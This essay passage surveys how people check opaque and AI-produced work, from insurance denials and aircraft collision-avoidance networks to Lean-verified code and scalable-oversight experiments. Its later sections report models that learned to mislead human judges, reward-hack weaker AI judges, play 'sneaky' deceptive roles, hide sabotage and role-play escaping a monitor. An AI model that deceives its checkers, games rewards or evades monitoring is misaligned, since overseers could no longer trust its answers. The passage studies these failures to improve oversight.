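A model that nobody can explain could probably meet the condition for some kinds of advice. If a language model recommends halving the dose of an antibiotic, and shows the patient's kidney result and the passage in the guideline that calls for a lower dose, the doctor can check both and judge the recommendation on them, however the model produced it. Suppose instead that a neural network combines 400 entries in a patient's record and reports a 31% risk of death within a month. The developer can describe the network's design, its training data and its accuracy in tests, which covers much of the FDA's list, but the doctor still has nothing to review for this patient. Test results only show how accurate the model has been on other patients, and a doctor who acts on them is relying primarily on the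 software, which the Act was meant to exclude. So the second model should not qualify under the statute, though a developer could argue from the guidance that it does.

The condition also concerns what a clinician could review, and the FDA cannot tell from a product's label whether anyone will read the guideline passage. Even doctors who see a model's reasons often follow wrong advice, as the experiments on explanations showed. The condition is barely relevant to tools like nH Predict, because they inform an insurer's payment decisions rather than a doctor's treatment decisions.

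### Laws that require a human to decide

Several US states have responded to cases like Lokken's by requiring a clinician to make denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also requires any AI tool an insurer uses to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas went further in 2025 and banned automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement.

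These laws would not have helped Lokken, even if Wisconsin had passed one. The federal law that defeated most of the plaintiffs' claims also overrides state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans make decisions, and another federal law exempts many employers' health plans from state rules. Since 2024, Medicare's own rules have required insurers to base these decisions on the individual patient, and Medicare officials have explained that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. Physicians or other suitable professionals already had to review denials before 2024.

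Requiring human review does little if the reviewer only signs the decision. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, whose doctors allegedly denied claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has called the system a simple way to speed up payments. In an eight-hour day, a doctor could review 32 cases at 15 minutes each or sign 28,800 at one a second. Either would satisfy a law that requires only that a physician make the decision.

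Regulators could use records that insurers already have or could easily keep to tell whether reviewers judge cases independently or defer to the software. The simplest record is the time spent on each case, although a slow reviewer may still defer. Another is how often reviewers disagree with the software's recommendations. If a doctor agrees 300 times in a row, either the software is almost always right or the doctor is not checking. A regulator could find out which by including a few cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, as researchers did with radiologists, or by having a second physician decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Pay and discipline records matter too, since a reviewer who loses a bonus for disagreeing is not independent. Elkins has ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors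 who make recommendations on this care, so the Lokken case may supply the first detailed evidence of this kind.

The federal government is also testing human review. Since January 2026, companies in six states have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, and a licensed clinician must approve every refusal. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so they have a reason to prefer clinicians who rarely disagree with the software.

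Human review can also fail when no software is involved. According to UnitedHealth, physicians alone made the naviHealth refusals that the inspector general examined, without using nH Predict, and insurers reversed 97% of those that patients appealed. If that account is accurate, a law requiring a physician to decide would have changed none of those refusals. The reversals happened because patients, or people acting for them, asked for a second decision.

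## Aircraft collision avoidance and AI-written software, checked against a specification

A physician's signature on an insurance denial is hard to check, because nobody has written down exactly what the right decision would be. Engineers can often state what a design must do before anyone builds it. If tests or proofs show that the design does this, they may accept it even when nobody can explain how it works. Researchers have tried this approach with neural networks that tell aircraft how to avoid one another.

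### From a table to 45 networks

Aviation authorities plan to replace the collision-avoidance system on today's large airliners with ACAS X, a family of systems that includes a drone version, ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right, either gently at 1.5 degrees per second or sharply at 3. Its designers calculated a score for each option in a vast number of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. The drone looks up the scores for the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and follows the advice with the best score.

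The table was too big for the computers on aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest models of one flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

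An engineer can look up any entry in the table and check whether it makes sense. A network consists of thousands of numerical weights, none of which means much alone, and it also gives advice for encounters that fall between the table's entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those simulations could not rule out bad advice in other encounters.

### Proving that a network turns away

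Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* how to prove facts about every encounter of a given kind at once. Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the node is "on") or zero otherwise ("off"). If you know which nodes are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a program can solve exactly. But 300 nodes can be on or off in 2^300 combinations, far too many to work through.

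A tiny network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The network takes a number x, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. Suppose some x in that range breaks the requirement. If x is zero or more, the output is x, so x would have to be more than 2. If x is negative, the output is −x, so x would have to be less than −2. Both are outside the range, so no such x exists.

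Reluplex searches for a violation in the same way. It first allows nodes' outputs not to match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a node into its "on" and "off" cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough. Unless it runs out of time, the search ends with an input that breaks the requirement or a proof that no such input exists.

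One requirement was that a network advise a sharp right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this for one network in a little over five hours. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. It failed to finish on a few other questions.

Reluplex also found an encounter in which one network gave the wrong advice. The aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, so the network was supposed to repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". It did neither, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it.

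Another failure led the team to reconsider the requirement instead of the network. They had expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, and the team had to decide whether they mattered. The networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advice, which the team judged acceptable. None of the ten requirements in the study stated that aircraft following the advice would not collide. Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

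### How rounding can undo a proof

The proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. When two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, a difference like this could change which one the system gives.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues added safeguards but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) then showed how to systematically find inputs for which a verifier's guarantee was false.

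Careful rounding inside the verifier does not fully solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the network on the aircraft or server may add numbers in a different order, or with different precision, than the proof assumes. They built networks that behave well in theory but badly on particular systems, and every verifier they tested missed this. Because these networks were designed to fail, they do not show that ordinary networks often fail this way, but they matter to anyone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust.

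### How large a network people can verify now

By 2026 the ACAS Xu questions had become a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools now get 116 seconds to answer each one, although some originally took days. The winning tool on the competition's main track answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

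An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition has 138 million, but the questions about large networks are much narrower. The largest is an image classifier, and a tool has to show that its label for one picture stays the same when some of the pixels, in some cases only one, change slightly. One set of questions covers vision transformers, which share a basic design with chatbots. Its two networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, whereas large chatbots have billions. Difficulty also depends on more than size. One researcher gave the eventual winner 60,000 questions about six mid-sized image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it ran out of time on 5% of them.

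Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, though the winner did so only once. The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input said to cause it. A claimed proof is harder to check, because the competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof that a separate program could verify, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. A false claim of proof may therefore go unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation.

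The tool in second place, Vibecheck, was largely written by AI. Its two developers built it with Claude Code in two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for a verifier by checking every entry. Using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, they ran a network on every entry in the table and stored the encounters it got wrong in a smaller second table. The aircraft consults the second table first and uses the network only if the encounter isn't there. If the original table has a million entries and the network gets 97% right, the second table needs 30,000 entries. The combined system always matches the original at the stored points, however opaque or inaccurate the network is. It took up almost a thousand times less space than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

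The guarantee does not cover encounters between the stored points. An earlier version of the method did cover them, by using verifiers on whole regions, but only for a small part of the problem. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. The method also treats the original table as correct, so it would preserve any mistake in it.

### What aviation regulators require

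As of late 2026, European and American regulators had guidance and proposals for machine learning in aircraft, but no finished set of rules specific to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it expects evidence in proportion to the risk. An applicant should be able to state what the system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, where its data came from, how the applicant tested it in normal and unusual conditions, and how people will monitor and override it.

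Under EASA's approach, an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, they have to show that the tool itself is dependable.

The second edition of EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them under supervision. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and operations in which nobody may be present, and took comments until August 12. It had also proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply those specifications to each area of aviation.

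The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US National Transportation Library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are drafting an industry standard that could help. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026.

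### A test, a review and a proof

Software engineers have more experience with specifications than the builders of neural networks, and AI has made proofs about software much cheaper. A cold store offers a simple example of what a proof adds. Suppose its manager wants a program that reports the warmest of the day's temperature readings, and an AI writes this:

```
warmest(readings):
    best = 0
    for each r in readings:
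        if r > best, set best to r
    return best
```

A test runs the program on chosen inputs. With refrigerator readings of 3, 5 and 4 degrees, the program correctly returns 5, and it would pass a thousand more tests with positive numbers. With freezer readings of −18, −21 and −19, it returns 0, which is not one of the readings.

In a code review, another person reads the program. An attentive reviewer would ask why "best" starts at 0, but a tired one might not, especially if the function is one of 40 in the same change.

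A proof covers every possible list of readings, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. If the specification requires the answer to be at least as high as every reading, the faulty program satisfies it, since 0 is higher than −18. An AI could prove this and Lean would accept the proof. If the specification also requires the answer to be one of the readings, no proof exists, and an attempt to write one would fail on the freezer case. With the stronger specification, the manager also has to decide what the program should return for an empty list, because that depends on whether a day without readings means a closed store or a broken sensor.

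### The zlib experiment

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it on the library's existing tests, which it passed, and then stated and proved theorems about the code. The fourth step, writing a faster version and proving that it does the same thing as the readable one, was still under way. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

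The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original, at every compression level. The first version covered data of less than one gigabyte, a limit the AI had chosen to make the proof easier. By June, the version on Lean's (2026) website let the user choose the maximum size.

The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, even though most users would care about that. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form. Running such a program on a few files would quickly show that it doesn't compress them, which is why engineers still need tests alongside proofs.

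*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later attempt by an outsider, kirancodes, to break the code. After removing the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know the code was verified, kirancodes had the agent run the program on malformed files. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, although such errors have been a problem in zlib for decades. It found two other bugs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

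### Who writes the specification

An AI can write much of a specification too. De Moura's March 2026 lecture *Lean* demonstrates one shortcut, which is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast, complicated one. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a branching data structure. The AI replied with about 70 lines, which contained a version that can handle very deep structures and a proof that the two versions always give the same result. A person can therefore learn what the new version does by reading only the original function.

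Amazon uses a similar idea for Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what. Amazon's engineers wrote a model in Lean about a tenth the size of the production code. According to de Moura's May 2026 slides, also titled *Lean*, they compare the two in about 100 million random tests every night. Testing gives less certainty than a proof about the production code, but it lets engineers write that code in a language other than Lean.

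De Moura argues that reading the specification and confirming that it matches what one meant "remains the human job". An AI can draft a specification from a request, but people rarely mention every requirement they care about. Someone who asks for encryption software may not think to require that it take the same time for every key. If the time varies, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the software, even when every output is correct. An expert would add this requirement, and a good model might too, but someone still has to decide whether the list is complete and which requirements to give up when they conflict.

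### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

Most AI-written code has no proof of correctness, so teams depend on tests and review. In July 2025 the software analytics company Faros AI published data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes than teams that used it little, but reviews took 91% longer. AI use was also associated with changes that were 154% larger on average and with 9% more bugs per developer. A team that merged 98% more changes, each 154% larger, would have about five times as much code to review. These figures are correlations. The longer reviews were not necessarily more careful, because a change may spend much of its review time waiting in a queue.

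AI-written code also seems to contain more faults. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, compared 320 open-source code changes written with AI and 150 written by people alone. Its tool found an average of 10.8 issues per change in those written with AI and 6.5 in the others. The company profits from concern about AI code, and its tool may flag AI habits more readily than human ones. De Moura cites a test by the security company Veracode in which 45% of code samples from more than 100 models failed basic security checks.

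In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the code-checking company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Even careful review can miss serious flaws. People reviewing human-written code in the encryption library OpenSSL missed Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed users' private data, for two years.

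There is less evidence on how well teams still know their own systems. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described a student team that could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls this "cognitive debt". It is one anecdote, though it fits the Anthropic experiment in which developers who learned a library with AI did worst on questions about finding errors. A team in this position can still test its program, but may not know what to test after changing it.

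### Radio chips with unreadable layouts

A physical product can be easier to accept than a program, because engineers can measure it. In a December 2024 paper in Nature Communications, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and colleagues described an AI method for designing parts of high-frequency radio chips. Designers normally build the metal structures on such chips from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, whose behaviour they can predict.

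The AI method instead divides an area into tiny squares, each with or without metal. A 16-by-16 grid allows about 10^77 layouts. A neural network trained on simulated examples predicts how each candidate would pass or reflect signals at different frequencies, and a search program changes squares until the prediction matches the request. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement.

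The researchers could check each layout without trusting the network that produced it, by simulating the layout with the well-established equations of electromagnetism. They then had chips made and measured them. The short, numerical specification stated how much of the signal should travel between each pair of connections at each frequency, which is a quantity that laboratory instruments measure.

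Measurement is limited too, because it covers only the chips tested, at the chosen temperatures and frequencies. When nobody understands a layout, it is hard to predict which other conditions might cause trouble. Sengupta also said that the tools still make mistakes that human designers have to correct.

### What an engineer signs for

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals the plans for a bridge or a public building and is responsible for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics bars engineers from signing plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. The society also holds that reviewing a finished document without having taken part in the design is not enough.

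The society's ethics board applied this to AI in Case 24-02, in which an engineer used AI software to produce design documents and checked them only briefly. The client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to stay in charge of the work, but it did not object to the software.

Read strictly, these rules would probably bar a licensed engineer from sealing a design like Sengupta's, since nobody can explain why each piece of metal is where it is. A more permissive reading is that the engineer directs the work by setting the requirements, choosing the tests and limiting how people may use the product. I find the second reading more workable, because engineers already sign for structures they analysed with software whose code they have never read.

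Relying on engineering software has gone wrong when nobody checked its answer by another method. In 1991 the concrete base of Norway's Sleipner A gas platform cracked and sank during a test in a fjord. Investigators found that the computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress in a critical part of the base by 47%. The engineers understood how concrete fails, so they could trace the fault and design a replacement.

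Many engineers never seal a design, because US states generally exempt those who work for manufacturers from licensing. Responsibility for a chip or an aircraft therefore usually falls on the company, which in aviation must also convince the regulator. Nobody may be responsible for free software, and zlib's licence disclaims any warranty.

An engineer who signs for an opaque design can honestly vouch for the requirements, the tests and the conditions of use. If the product fails in a condition that nobody listed, a new test can reproduce the failure but may not reveal its cause. Without knowing the cause, the engineer cannot tell which other products share the fault, and may have to withdraw them all.

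## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI

Someone deciding whether an AI's legal argument or physics calculation is right often can't compare it with numbers set in advance, as an engineer can when approving an opaque radio chip. They may also know less about the subject than the AI system does. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight. In most of their experiments, they use questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from the judges, and count how often the judges are right with and without help.

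### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

A judge can simply read an answer and decide whether it sounds right. AI companies have trained chatbots on such judgments. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, the training doesn't discourage it.

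*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model with human feedback affects people's ability to judge its answers, using models that were very small by today's standards. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

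| Task and training signal | Judges' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

After the training, judges approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the worst case, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

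The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics that looked relevant, while the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests a student typically tried. A student accepted one of these programs as correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the task's full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%.

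The programming result came from the way Wen and colleagues rewarded the model. They had noticed that students wrote easy tests, so they imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. The short time limits also matter, because a judge with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But the people whose ratings train chatbots often spend about a minute on each rating.

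### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

For example, one model might claim that a pile of 1,024 invoices adds up to £51,200, and the other might deny it. The first model must give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the subtotals must add up to £51,200. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second model points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge looks at it.

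This works only if the second model can find the wrong half and the question breaks into parts that a judge can check. Most questions don't break up so neatly. In practice the debaters write short essays, and a dishonest debater can hide a weak step in an argument too complicated for the judge to follow.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

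Reading one debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison experiment, judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50% accuracy because so many of them held a mistaken view, so a debate that only confused them all into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The final figure corresponds to 53 of 92 judges being right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in 11. The difference between the final scores with debate and with a single adviser could also be due to chance.

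In a reanalysis of answers they had already collected, the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after a debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident. An overseer could accept those judgments and send the rest to an expert.

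An earlier trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result. When people judged claims about COVID-19, AI debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3.

### Judges who could simply have agreed

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time, so always believing it would have been no more accurate than guessing. Real assistants are usually right more often than that, so any help in checking them has to make people more accurate than they would be if they always agreed with the assistant.

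Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran this harder test in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. It was right on three of each person's four questions, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. The participants averaged 71%.

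Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, in a one-round debate. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall score (73% compared with 69%) was not reliably higher.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by the same AI. That half scored 73% and the others 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, which is related to the automation bias that doctors show.

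These results qualify a more hopeful early finding. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of general knowledge, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This suggests that many answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

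### Critics

A critic is a model that points out what is wrong with another model's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 which found that AI critics helped people spot flaws in summaries and code but also invented flaws.

Elasky and colleagues then used AI judges to test when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming task or a logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score averaged how well it identified right solutions and wrong ones. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

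In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. More rounds of argument did not help in any pairing, so one good objection seems to provide nearly all the benefit. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

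Training can also teach a critic to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had seen the same thing with human judges.

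The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a complicated error.

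### Answers written to be checked

Debate and critics give the judge extra material to read. A third method trains the strong model to write answers that are easier to check.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training game between two models. A small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A strong model earns a reward in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model accepts, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that fool the small model. The small model then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

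As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. So the training that makes honest answers clearer also makes the model better at deceiving people. The developer knows which role the model is playing, but a reader given a clear, well-organised solution does not.

Models trained to give easily checked answers are less often correct than models trained only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose leaving the strong model unchanged and training a second one to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answer. The translation might not match the original reasoning, just as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. This mismatch doesn't matter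 to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, as long as every translated step holds.

### When the checker falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful checking changes as the gap in strength between the checker and the model being checked widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among the players. In the debate game, a judge must choose the right side. In the third game, a model hides a malicious flaw in a program and a guard looks for it. In the fourth, a role-playing exercise, an AI tries to escape from a company and a monitor tries to stop it.

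The researchers gave each model a rating in each game, like a chess rating. If the checker's rating is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). That is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 9% when the gap is 400 points and 1% when it is 800. They related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured on a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11.

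They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. At a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. Even the debate figure isn't encouraging, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimated chances are lower for stronger systems.

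In the debate game, stronger debaters didn't win more often than weaker ones, but stronger judges did better, so improving the judge helps. In the hidden-flaw game, stronger models didn't hide flaws any better, and they beat the guard more often only because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended.

Engels and colleagues describe the games as unrealistic because the models were told to deceive, the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The players were also all AI systems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well human checkers would do.

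The checkers also mostly had only words to judge from, so the estimates are more relevant to advice or a long argument than to a claim like the attack on HAWK, which simple software could test.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experiments like these need a correct answer key, and for hard questions the key can contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) is a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical calculation would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI, and the answers are nearly impossible to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

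At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. They went back to the specialists who had set those problems, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in each case.

When two independent calculations reach the same unguessable number, both are probably right, because separate mistakes would rarely produce the same answer. But some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the answer key and the model were not entirely independent. Re-examination also happened only when a specialist and Astra disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake they both made, for example by relying on the same faulty formula.

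A month earlier, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had reported worse problems in older tests. One was a set of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. An audit of 98 questions on which a model's answer had been marked wrong traced the mark to errors in the test for 86 questions, to the grading for four and to the model for eight. Without the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. In a second test, of condensed matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

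The same errors would do more damage if a developer used the key to train a model, because the model would lose reward for correct answers. Now that models can be more accurate than the key, a disagreement between them is a reason to recheck both. But rechecking takes time from the few people who can do the calculation themselves.

### A person for the assumptions, Lean for the rest

In November 2026, the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov proposed another way to divide the work in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. In their proposal, an AI agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model, lists every assumption it has to make, and writes a proof that its conclusion follows. Lean checks the proof. A scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and can reject them and have the agent try again.

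One of the test problems shows why a person needs to check the assumptions. Someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten were black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. How likely is the next ball to be black? With a common choice for how the boxes vary (a beta distribution), the answer is about 84% if each ball goes back into the box and about 82% if it stays out. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, so only a person who knows how the balls were drawn can say which one fits.

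Medvedev and colleagues tried this on four problems, including how long a cup of coffee takes to cool to 60 °C and how many fish live in a lake. Two AI agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on each problem separately and got every answer right. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. Some problems took up to six rounds of human review.

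The problems were simple, and the researchers knew what a good answer looked like. The experiment measured how much people had to read but didn't measure how often they would approve a bad assumption. Reviewers also need to read Lean, which few scientists can do. The method can only prove what follows from a statistical model that somebody has accepted as linking theory to data. It can't prove a scientific theory from data, because a theory goes beyond the observations that support it.

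Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that agreement among AI models is not independent verification, which counts against having another model approve the assumptions when a team is short of reviewers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*. A model that has learned an error in training will repeat it whenever asked, and having the model check itself may reinforce the error.

Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time.

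Carro and colleagues found signs of this problem when they replaced the human judges with AI models. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several companies' models and gave them different personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the correct one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, so using different models seems to help.

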